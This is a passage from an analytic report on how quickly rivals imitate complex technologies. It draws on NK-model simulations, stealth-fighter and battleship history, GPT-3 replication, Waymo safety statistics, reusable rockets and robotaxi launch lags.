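In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) used a model of this kind to study why competitors often fail to match a successful company whose strategy is public. He left out the usual barriers, such as scarce resources, so that only the number of elements and their interactions could protect the leader. He showed that once many elements interact, finding the best configuration is intractable, meaning that no known method is sure to find it in a reasonable time. A rival therefore has to improve its own system step by step or copy the leader's. Rivkin found that in complex systems, firms that improve step by step soon get stuck on low local peaks, and firms that copy a whole strategy perform much worse if they make even small mistakes.

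Interactions make copying errors more damaging because an error in one decision also changes the contributions of the decisions that depend on it. Suppose a rival copies each of N decisions correctly with probability 95%, and its errors are independent. The probability of a perfect copy is 0.95^N, which is 60% for ten decisions and 0.6% for 100. But a rival may not need a perfect copy. A decision's contribution is preserved if the rival correctly copies that decision and the K others it depends on. The probability of this is 0.95^(K+1), which is 95% when K is 0 and 57% when K is 10.

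If the leader's average contribution is 0.70 and a disrupted one falls to 0.50, the rival's copy performs at 0.69 when K is 0 and at 0.61 when K is 10, even though the expected number of errors is the same. Having many parts makes a perfect copy unlikely, but an imperfect copy is much worse than the original only if the parts interact. To keep 95% of the contributions intact when K is 10, the rival would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

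The calculation overstates the damage from errors because it assumes that an error in one part spoils every contribution that depends on that part. Most small errors in engineering do less damage, and a rival can often find and fix them. The calculation also treats the error rate as fixed, although a published design or an experienced new employee can lower it.

### When the originator copies itself

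A leader also has to reproduce its own success, such as when a taxi company opens in a second city. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) simulated an originator repeating its own strategy and a rival imitating it, where the originator had better but still imperfect information. Both found simple strategies easy to reproduce and very intricate ones hard. The originator's advantage was greatest at moderate complexity.

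The table uses the same arithmetic to show the share of contributions each side keeps intact if the originator gets 1% of decisions wrong and the rival gets 5% wrong.

| K | Originator | Rival | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 33 |
| 40 | 66% | 12% | 54 |
| 100 | 36% | 1% | 36 |
| 300 | 5% | 0% | 5 |

The difference peaks when K is just under 40. If the rival's error rate falls to 2%, the peak moves to a K of about 68 and the greatest difference shrinks to 25 points. The "moderate" level of complexity therefore depends on how much more the originator knows than the rival, which agrees with Rivkin's finding that the most protective level varies with the originator's information. A very complex system protects its originator less than a moderately complex one because the originator also struggles to repeat it.

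### How the arrangement of interactions matters

The number of interactions may matter less than which parts they connect. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, simulated groups of 100 firms, each with 24 decisions divided into four modules of six. Each firm had 120 dependencies between decisions, an average of five per decision, arranged in one of three ways. In the modular design, every dependency was inside a module. In the nearly modular design, they moved three of the 120 to link different modules. In the non-modular design, they scattered all 120 at random.

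For the first 100 periods, the firms innovated by testing a change to one randomly chosen decision in each module every period and keeping the change if that module's performance rose. Then innovation stopped, and the worst tenth of firms began copying modules from the best tenth whenever those modules performed better than their own. The researchers re-ranked the firms each period, up to period 500, and repeated every experiment 100 times.

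Innovation worked about equally well in the modular and nearly modular designs, and much worse in the non-modular one, where a change that helped one module often harmed another. By period 100, the performance gap between the best and worst tenths was 0.10 in the modular design, 0.11 in the nearly modular one and 0.20 in the non-modular one. Copying then closed the gap by about period 325 in the modular design. In the nearly modular design, copying narrowed the gap but never closed it, although only 2.5% of the dependencies crossed between modules. In the non-modular design, copying widened the gap, because the copied modules didn't fit the imitators' other modules and made those modules perform worse.

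In the next version, imitators could also copy the links between modules without error. That almost closed the gap in the nearly modular design, but a gap remained in the non-modular one. Ethiraj and colleagues explain this with an example in which the leader's four modules perform at 0.74, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.85. The imitator copies the last three but keeps its own first module because it scores 0.78, compared with the leader's 0.74. That module disrupts two of the copied ones, and the imitator stays about 0.03 behind. When imitators judged each copied module by the performance of the whole firm, the nearly modular gap closed by period 431. The non-modular gap shrank a great deal but hadn't closed by period 500.

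When imitators had to guess about one decision in each module, their errors kept them behind the leaders even in the modular design, which had no links between modules, and they would have done better not to copy at all.

These results depend on the assumption that each firm has its own pattern of links between modules. This is reasonable for how a company organises its departments, but less so for a machine, where physics imposes many of the same dependencies on everyone. A heavier battery, for example, affects braking distance in every car. The periods also don't measure replication lag, since only the ten worst firms copy in any one period and the gap disappears only when the whole population has converged. The narrower lesson for AI is that a few dependencies between modules can defeat a rival that copies the modules one at a time, and that it helps to judge each change by the performance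 of the whole system.

Ethiraj and colleagues give examples from industry. Airlines quickly copied one another's price cuts and frequent-flyer programmes, which had little to do with the rest of their operations. Rivals gained much less from copying parts of Southwest Airlines' strategy, in which short direct flights, quick turnarounds and a standardised fleet supported one another. IBM's dominance in computer hardware began to decline at about the time it adopted the System/360, a modular design for which other companies could make compatible devices. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

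### What happened in real factories

Evidence from manufacturing gives less support to the idea that complexity delays imitation. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, studied how quickly companies moved production of new products to other countries and how quickly competitors imitated those products. They found that the time to imitation depended on how widely competitors knew the manufacturing process and how far the originator kept recombining its capabilities to improve the product or process. They did not report complexity or the ease of writing the knowledge down as determinants of imitation time, although the ease of writing it down did affect how quickly a company could transfer production internally.

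This counts against any simple rule that more complex products take longer to imitate. It is still compatible with the NK arithmetic, in which complexity hinders imitators through the errors they make. If competitors already know how the process works, their error rate is close to zero and K hardly matters. At an error rate of 0.1%, a contribution that depends on ten other decisions is preserved 99% of the time. On this reading, interactions delay rivals mainly when only the leader knows how the parts fit together.

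A company that keeps improving its product can stay ahead even if the product is quite easy to copy, because a rival that copies last year's version still has to catch up with this year's. Leading language-model developers have stayed ahead this way since 2023, with rivals typically matching each model only after the leader has released newer ones.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

The strongest argument that complexity slows imitation concerns weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that even a rich country with stolen blueprints can't copy them quickly. It compares Germany's imitation of a British battleship before the First World War with China's imitation of an American stealth fighter.

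HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had been building warships for little more than ten years, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that drove the new ship. German yards had known of the idea of a battleship armed only with big guns since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Even so, Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hitting.

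The American F-22 fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, some 20 years after work on it began. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China had examined the wreck of an F-117, an older stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. China also spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Gilli and Gilli nonetheless judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably electronics. China had also struggled with older technology. At one point the engines in its copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

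In a stealth aircraft, the shape and the flight-control software depend on each other. A shape that hides an aircraft from radar also makes it fly badly, so software has to correct its flight continuously. Without this software, the F-117 could not taxi in a straight line. Designers with better software can therefore choose a stealthier shape. The J-20 has small extra wings in front of the main ones, which help with stability but make it easier to detect from the front. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, suggests that problems with the control software may explain that choice. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can also spoil an aircraft's stealth.

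According to Gilli and Gilli, a fighter had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. A thousandfold increase in components means a millionfold increase in the pairs that could conflict, although most pairs never interact. Design knowledge is also spread across more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the newer F-35, so a spy or defector can now reveal only a small fraction of what a company knows.

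However, the difference in lag may come from the starting point as well as from complexity, because Germany began much closer to the frontier than China did. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp already gave about as much protection as eight inches of British plate, whereas Chinese factories in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet fighter designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

Complexity has also slowed the leader. Gilli and Gilli note that weapon development used to take months and now takes years or even decades. The F-22 took about 20 years to go from the start of the project to service, roughly as long as the J-20. The ratio of imitation time to innovation time was therefore about 1, compared with Mansfield's average of 0.70 for ordinary industrial products. If the J-20 is still inferior, the true ratio is higher. But part of the long lag comes from the length of the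 original project.

The cost evidence is weaker still. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. They put China's saving at only 14% to 20%, but those prices imply 16% to 30%. The price of one aircraft also mainly reflects the cost of building it, so it is poor evidence of how much China saved on development.

The article started an argument among specialists in military technology. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated it in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal, and Robert Farley criticised it in a series of articles. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that export controls and intellectual property law also keep technology from spreading, and that the Gillis had paid little attention to the arms trade, through which countries acquire technology legally.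 If he is right, some of China's delay came from American policy. Farley also observed that China was ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis replied that stealth had spread remarkably slowly, given that in 1962 a Soviet physicist had published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections. They added that second place may be worth little when a small defect can reveal an aircraft to radar.

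China has since solved much of the production problem. Firstpost's *More 5th-generation fighter jets with China, more combat-hardened pilots in Russia* cites estimates by Justin Bronk of the British defence institute RUSI that the J-20 fleet grew from around 50 in 2020 to at least 320 in 2025, and annual output from about 20 to 120. That fleet is much larger than the 194 aircraft in the F-22 programme. Meta-Defense's *With 400 J-20, J-35, and J-16 produced each year* (2026) cites a lower output estimate of 70 to 80 a year from the defence publisher Janes. These are outsiders' estimates, based partly on construction numbers seen on the jets, as TWZ's *How Many J-20 Stealth Fighters Does China Actually Have* describes.

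It is less clear whether the J-20 has matched the F-22. According to The Aviationist (2025), China's newest fighter engine, the WS-15, might still not equal the best Western engines in performance or materials. In June 2026, a US Air Force analysis found that China regarded advanced technology as the foundation of American stealth. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports the analysis's conclusion that the United States had succeeded by treating stealth as just one component of integrated air warfare. If the analysis is right, China made the same mistake as imitators in the simulation who copy good modules without the links, but an air force is not a neutral judge of its main rival.

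China was therefore 12 years behind in putting a stealth fighter into service, and at least 21 years behind in fielding an equal one if the J-20's critics are right. Stolen files probably shortened the lag. According to The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets*, the US Air Force said in 2016 that the thefts had saved China a great deal of development time and millions of dollars on components.

### A network with billions of interacting parts

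Interacting parts do not always make a system hard to copy. Meta took about 78 days to produce a model similar to GPT-3 in ability and equal in size, even though GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the best value of each depends on many others. A rival that set those values by hand, with an error rate of one in a billion, would make about 175 mistakes, and its chance of a perfect copy would be about one in 10^76.

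Meta repeated the procedure that had produced the parameters instead of copying them, and training software found new values. For every parameter, the software calculates which small change would reduce the model's error, given the current values of all the others, then adjusts them all together. This avoids the trap in the NK model, where a firm changes one decision at a time. Training also doesn't have to arrive at the leader's values, because very different sets of parameters can perform about equally well. If the leader releases the trained model, a rival can download an exact copy.

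The complexity of a product is different from the complexity of the procedure that makes it. In a footnote, Ethiraj and colleagues mention a related idea, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A billion digits of pi fill a very long file, but a short program can generate them. A trained network is less simple, because its program also needs the training data, which may run to trillions of words. But a rival needs only the part it doesn't already have, and that part is short if the data are on the public web and the method is in a paper.

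In two American cases, the original owner had the finished product but had lost part of the procedure for making it. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the government tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that success took ten years and more than $90 million. The United States also stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, and a study commissioned in 2017 estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what the country had originally paid for the fleet.

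The Soviet Union had the same difficulty with American submarine propellers. A spy ring supplied information on how to make them quiet, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

| Case | Product | Procedure | Time to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters | Largely automatic and public | 7 to 23 months |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | Large ship | Skills that German industry largely had | 3 to 5 years |
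| Fogbank | One material | Poorly recorded, staff gone | About 10 years |
| F-22 | Up to about 300,000 components | Thousands of specialists, much of it unwritten | 12 years to a rougher match |

Ranking by the number of parts in the product would put GPT-3 last in this table and Fogbank first. Ranking by the complexity of the procedure works better, but it would be circular to call a procedure complex because rivals took a long time to repeat it. A fair measure has to be possible before the rival starts. For imitation, N could be the number of choices a rival must make for itself, excluding those that a publication answers or that software makes automatically, and K could be the number of other such choices that each one depends on.

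### Applying the distinction to a language model and a car

A developer training a model like GPT-3 has to choose the model's size and design, the mixture of data, the training settings, and how to spread the work over thousands of chips. Some of these choices interact. For example, the best step size for adjusting the parameters depends on the model's size and how many examples it processes at once. But developers can try many combinations on small models first, and OpenAI had published much of what a rival needed. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's exact training settings were worth little to a rival, which suggests that the remaining choices were not very hard to get right.

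Developers build newer language models with longer procedures, such as the successive rounds of training that Z.ai used for GLM-5. A later round can damage skills learned in an earlier one, so the developer has to tune the rounds together. By the proposed measure, rivals should take longer to reproduce recent models than they took to reproduce GPT-3. The recorded lags have not grown, so any effect was small or offset by other changes.

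A driverless car contains networks that a company trains much as it would train a text model. A rival with suitable data can repeat that training, and the number of parameters is no more of an obstacle than it is for a chatbot. The car is harder to copy because it also depends on choices that training does not make. Suppose a company moves a lidar unit to a new position on the roof. This changes the unit's blind spots, so recordings from the old position fit the new car less well and the company may have to retrain its perception network. The new position may also collect more dirt, which affects the cleaning equipment and the maintenance schedule. If the car's software is uncertain more often in the rain, the remote staff will have more requests to answer. Engineers and managers have to adjust the roof, cleaning equipment, depot and staffing together because no training program does, and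 much of what they learn applies only to their own vehicle.

A driverless taxi service therefore has a more complex procedure than a language model, even though it may have fewer parameters. This comparison supports the structure hypothesis over a version of the difficulty hypothesis that measures difficulty by the number of parts. It doesn't show how much of the difference in lags comes from interactions, because nobody has counted the hand-made choices in either procedure, and a car company also has to buy expensive equipment and run slow tests.

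The distinction leads to a prediction that does not follow from the difficulty hypothesis. If a company builds its driving software as one network, training handles many of the interactions that engineers previously had to manage between separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Newcomers using this method should therefore match the leader's driving in demonstrations fairly quickly, but lag further behind in making the vehicle, depot and remote staff work together as a dependable service.

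## Why slow and rare feedback delays a rival

A developer that has a car, a depot and remote staff still has to test whether they work together. Testing can be slow because a single trial takes a long time, as when a robot's gripper works for weeks before wear makes it drop parts. It can also be slow because the failures that matter are so rare that a developer needs millions of trials to see one. A company with more money can find rare failures sooner by running more cars, since ten times as many cars encounter them ten times as often. Money helps much less when each trial is slow, because ten grippers take just as long to wear out as one.

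### Learning cycles

If a rival needs n feedback cycles in sequence and each takes time T, its project takes at least nT, and its lag is at least nT minus any head start. Running more trials at once doesn't reduce these minimums, because the rival has to see the result of one change before it can choose the next.

The table gives the minimum time for a rival that needs 20 successive cycles. The times for the text benchmark and the robot are assumptions. The fleet rows give the average wait for a failure that happens once in 10 million miles. The first uses roughly Waymo's mileage, which the company reports as over 4 million miles a week, and the second uses a tenth of that. The rocket row uses the roughly eight months between the first two flights of Zhuque-3, a Chinese reusable rocket.

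| Test | Time per cycle | Cycles a year | Time for 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text benchmark, run overnight | 1 day | 365 | 20 days |
| Factory robot with a fault that takes a month to appear | 1 month | 12 | 20 months |
| Fleet driving 4 million miles a week | 2.5 weeks | 21 | 1 year |
| Fleet driving 400,000 miles a week | 25 weeks | 2 | 10 years |
| New rocket | 8 months | 1.5 | 13 years |

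These figures leave out the time engineers spend devising a fix, but a fleet can reveal several unrelated faults in the same month, and the company can fix them together. Text developers don't always get a result overnight. If a change requires a new training run of three months, as Epoch AI assumes, the developer gets four cycles a year, fewer than the robot company. Text developers have the advantage only when they can test a change on a small or finished model.

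A follower may also need fewer cycles than the leader did, because it knows which approach worked. If that knowledge cuts the number from 20 to five, the smaller fleet needs two and a half years instead of ten, while the text developer saves only 15 days.

### How far a car must drive without a failure

For rare failures, a developer can calculate how much testing it needs. If a car fails at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the company must drive so far that a car with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

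e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach that total. Google's fleet, then 55 driverless cars, had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company would need only 4 million miles without one.

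With 3,000 cars instead of 100, the 12.5 years shrink to five months if the cars never stop. A company with enough money can therefore avoid most of the delay by buying more cars. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 cars. At 4 million miles a week, each car drives about 1,000 miles a week, compared with 4,200 for a car that never stops. At Waymo's pace, 3,000 cars would need about 21 months.

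Even a car much safer than a human driver may fail this test. A car as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it rises to about 578 million.

Measuring a rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The 100 cars in their example would need 400 years to drive that far, and 3,000 cars would need 13 years.

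### Waymo's record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through the end of March, so the company drove about 50 million from April through June.

This does not yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Its record includes at least one death, from a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car whose driver fled, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may well not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes such cases too. The RAND figure also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo compares itself with human drivers only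 on surface streets in five areas.

The results for injuries are much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. At the human rate of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, the 3/r distance is 14 million miles, and Waymo has driven 19 times that. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

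These are Waymo's own calculations, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Clubic, it also found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, but in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

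Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which it had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. That comparison answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers.

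### Why a rival cannot borrow the miles

A rival can copy Waymo's methods, since the company publishes its crash list, mileage and human comparison rates. Rivals can also use the list to see where to look for remaining problems, since about half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. But they can't use Waymo's miles to learn how a different car would behave.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A rival's car differs in its sensors and their positions, its software and its braking distance, so the assumption fails from the start. Even a rival that bought the same vehicle model would have this problem if it fitted its own software.

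Strictly, the assumption fails for Waymo too. Its 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, and Waymo explains that splitting them up would leave too few miles in each group for firm conclusions. If the company changed its software every six weeks, each release would cover about 24 million miles. That is enough to test for serious injuries but less than a tenth of the miles needed to test for deaths. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) also announced a new version of its Ojai vehicle, which started with no public record. New roads raise the same difficulty. Tucson.com reports that Waymo, despite its long record on city streets, paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones.

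A follower is therefore effectively less than 271 million miles behind. Some of the leader's old miles are no longer useful, and the rest count only if later changes were small or well tested. Waymo assesses every new configuration before release, using tests of the vehicle, its driving and its operation. A rival has to build its own assessment process and show that it works, most convincingly with road miles. So the leader's long record is most useful as evidence that its process for approving new software is reliable.

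### Why the next nine can cost as much as the last

Karpathy's "march of nines", in which every tenfold reduction in failures takes about the same amount of work, has a statistical explanation. A self-driving car can fail for thousands of reasons, some of which occur every day and others once in a million miles. Engineers find and fix the common ones first. The remaining failures are rarer, so a team has to drive farther to encounter each one, and fixing it reduces the overall failure rate very little.

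By the 3/r rule, proving each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles as the last, and with a fixed fleet it would also take ten times as long. Karpathy's equal steps can hold at high reliability only if the company enlarges its fleet or improves its other tests about as fast as failures become rarer.

He told Patel that his five years at Tesla covered two or three nines, though he wasn't sure of the number. That works out to 20 to 30 months per nine. METR estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's software doubled about every 20 months, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take about five and a half years. The two figures measure reliability differently, so neither is a good basis for predicting when a particular company will finish.

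Fleet size affects the lag more. Suppose a leader drives 4 million miles a week, a rival drives 400,000, and both already have cars good enough to pass each test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free miles | Leader | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 5 days | 7.5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7.5 weeks | 17 months | 16 months |
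| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 17 months | 14 years | 13 years |

A smaller fleet therefore puts the rival further behind at each additional nine of reliability. This disadvantage is hard to overcome, because a company that still needs a driver in every car has to pay for both the car and the driver on each test mile. A rival that can afford to match the leader's fleet removes the disadvantage, as the resources hypothesis would predict.

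### Whether the standard or the physical world is to blame

Rivals may match text models quickly only because customers forgive mistakes from a chatbot that they would not forgive from a car. Patel made a version of this argument to Karpathy, saying that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that were far from such a standard early that year. They answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work.

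This objection is correct about the number of trials. The 3/r rule applies to text as much as to cars, so a developer that wants to show fewer than one serious error in 100 million tasks must run 300 million tasks without one. But the text trials can finish much sooner. If each task needs a minute of computing and the developer runs 100,000 at once, it finishes in about 50 hours. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours, and the developer can't speed up traffic. Patel made a similar point himself when he added that a coding agent would finish seven years' worth of work in much less than seven years.

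The 50-hour figure assumes that a program can recognise errors. If a lawyer or doctor has to spend ten minutes checking each answer, 300 million answers take 50 million hours, more than four times as long as the driving. Some errors also appear late, such as a badly worded contract clause that nobody notices until a dispute. The test questions must also resemble real use, including rare and odd requests. A text model for legal or medical work could therefore take longer to validate than a driverless taxi if it were held to the same standard.

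The required standard therefore sets the number of trials, and the task determines how long each one takes and who can judge it. Both belong to what this report calls structure, so the objection doesn't support the difficulty hypothesis, but it does count against any explanation based only on the physical world. Nearly all the lags recorded for language models are lags in benchmark scores, which don't measure how fast a rival would match a model with a rate of one serious error in 100 million.

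A low standard for release also speeds up learning, because customers can find the faults. A chatbot developer can release a flawed model to millions of customers, but a car company has to find the dangerous faults before customers ride in its cars.

### Simulation, near misses and staged release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release. According to the engineering site GlobalSpec, they had in mind supplements such as accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies.

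A simulator lets a developer repeat a rare event thousands of times. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence about deaths because Waymo had driven too few miles to measure them directly. However, they cover only crashes that human drivers have had. The software may fail in ways that no human driver does, and the simulator will include those failures only if somebody has thought of them or seen them on the road.

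Jayaraj suggests that driving is easier to simulate than handling objects, because the shape of the road and the physics of the vehicle limit what can happen. He mentions GAIA-3, a 15-billion-parameter model that Wayve uses to generate driving situations for testing. Such tools should help followers more than leaders, since a company with few cars has the most to gain from a substitute for miles driven on real roads. Jayaraj still expects a team to check the real machine and to keep comparing it with the simulator as parts wear.

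Near misses are another substitute. If a car brakes dangerously hard once in 10,000 miles, 30,000 miles without such an event are enough to show an improvement. But estimating deaths from hard braking requires knowing how many near misses there are for each death, and that ratio may differ between self-driving cars and human drivers. Waymo's results show how much such ratios can differ. Its rate of crashes with any injury is 82% below the human rate. If serious crashes had fallen by the same proportion, it would have had about ten instead of three. An estimate based on all injury crashes would therefore have overstated Waymo's serious crashes about threefold, and for another company's car such an estimate could be too low.

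Most developers also release in stages. They begin with a person behind the wheel, remove that person in one district, and then add streets, weather and cities as the driving record grows. Each stage limits the harm while the cars accumulate miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing the cars early may improve them sooner and save more lives overall, but the public reaction to a bad crash could stop the whole industry. Regulators also need good data to decide when a company may move to the next stage. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, warned that the current US data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, Infobae reports.

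### Reusable rockets

Landing rocket boosters is a test case outside AI, with slow trials, many interacting parts and rich competitors. A booster is the lowest stage of a rocket, and a company that can land it can reuse it. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015, and nobody else landed a booster after an orbital launch for almost ten years.

| Developer | Rocket | First recovery after an orbital launch | Lag behind SpaceX |
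|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Origin (United States) | New Glenn | November 2025 | 9.9 years |
| Chinese state programme | Long March-10B | July 2026 | 10.6 years |
| LandSpace (China) | Zhuque-3 | August 2026 | 10.7 years |

The Long March-10B came down into a net at sea, and Zhuque-3 landed on legs in the desert, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Any developer that had not recovered an orbital booster by December 2026 was 11 years behind, and its lag was still growing.

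Slow feedback in flight explains little of these lags, even though they are as long as the slow-feedback argument would suggest. On its first flight, in December 2025, Zhuque-3 reached orbit but failed late in the landing. This was one of two failed Chinese landing attempts that month, according to Space.com's *Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight*. Its chief commander, Dai Zheng, told Xinhua that the rocket was still supersonic at low altitude and had only one chance to land. The second flight succeeded, so LandSpace needed two flights rather than 20, and the wait between them accounts for about eight months of a lag of more than ten years.

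The rest of the delay must have come before the first flight, when developers decided to try, raised the money, and developed engines and a large rocket, with many ground tests along the way. Those tests have feedback cycles too, but much shorter ones. The two Chinese recoveries came 40 days apart and used different methods, which suggests that shared conditions, such as funding and suppliers, mattered more than either developer's trials. A failed landing also does fairly little harm, more like a chatbot's error than the crash of a taxi with passengers in it, because by then the upper stage is already carrying the customer's satellite to orbit.

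All three rivals have matched a demonstration, but dependable reuse is much further off for LandSpace. It planned to fly a recovered booster again within six months of the landing, according to Newsbeast's *Νέα εποχή για το κινεζικό διαστημικό πρόγραμμα* (2026). Its rocket can carry 14.2 tonnes to low orbit when it does not have to land, compared with 22.8 for Falcon 9. SpaceX flew Falcon 9 165 times in 2025. At that rate, it will encounter a fault that affects one flight in 100 about every seven months. A rival that flies five times a year will wait 20 years on average, so rare failures are likely to delay its service far more than they delayed its first landing.

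## How long rivals took to field driverless cars

Driverless taxis allow a fuller comparison than reusable rockets, because more companies have tried to build them and several now carry passengers every day. The starting date depends on what counts as fielding a driverless car. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in an October 2015 demonstration a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. Waymo launched its first commercial service in Phoenix in 2018, as Jacobs notes in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*, but kept employees at the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the public in Phoenix rides without an employee in the car.

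The fairest standard for rivals is the one Waymo met in 2020, a public ride with no company employee in the car. Looser standards make the lag look much shorter. In May 2021, seven months after Waymo met that standard, Baidu began public rides in a Beijing park with nobody at the wheel, but a staff member still sat in the passenger seat. Baidu first carried passengers without staff in August 2022, in Wuhan and Chongqing. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with safety monitors, employees who ride along to stop the car if necessary, and removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. January may be too early a date for the whole fleet, since Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, suggested in August that the Austin cars had only just begun running without monitors.

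### The first rides without staff

| Company | Work began | First public rides with no employee in the car | Lag behind Waymo | Length of own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | October 2020 | – | nearly 12 years |
| Cruise | 2013 | February 2022 | 16 months | about 8 years |
| Baidu | 2013 | August 2022 | 22 months | about 9 years |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | spring 2023 | about 2.5 years | about 6.5 years |
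| WeRide | 2017 | by early 2025 | at most 4.4 years | at most 8 years |
| Zoox | 2014 | September 2025 | 4.9 years | about 11 years |
| Tesla | 2016 | January 2026 | 5.3 years | about 9 years |

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, followed Waymo after 16 months and Baidu did so after 22. Rivals took seven, 18 and 23 months to replicate GPT-3. The fastest rivals therefore replicated the first driverless service about as quickly as a large language model, although Waymo had needed nearly 12 years to launch it. The first lag may have been less than four months, because the Chinese start-up AutoX announced public rides in Shenzhen with nobody else in the car in January 2021, but it later turned to developing a car for private buyers.

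So rivals are not always slow to replicate physical capabilities. The claim that they are slow can be true only of the typical rival or of dependable service.

The lags were short because the rivals started early, though, not because they copied quickly. Cruise started almost five years after Google and took about three and a half years less, so it finished 16 months behind. On average, the six rivals in the table took about three-quarters as long as Waymo, close to the 70% that Mansfield found for ordinary industrial products. Meta's replication of GPT-3 took 85% as long as the original. Relative to the original project, the taxi took no longer to copy than the language model, but the taxi projects were far longer. If Cruise had started only after Waymo succeeded in October 2020 and had worked at the same pace, it would have carried its first passengers in about 2029.

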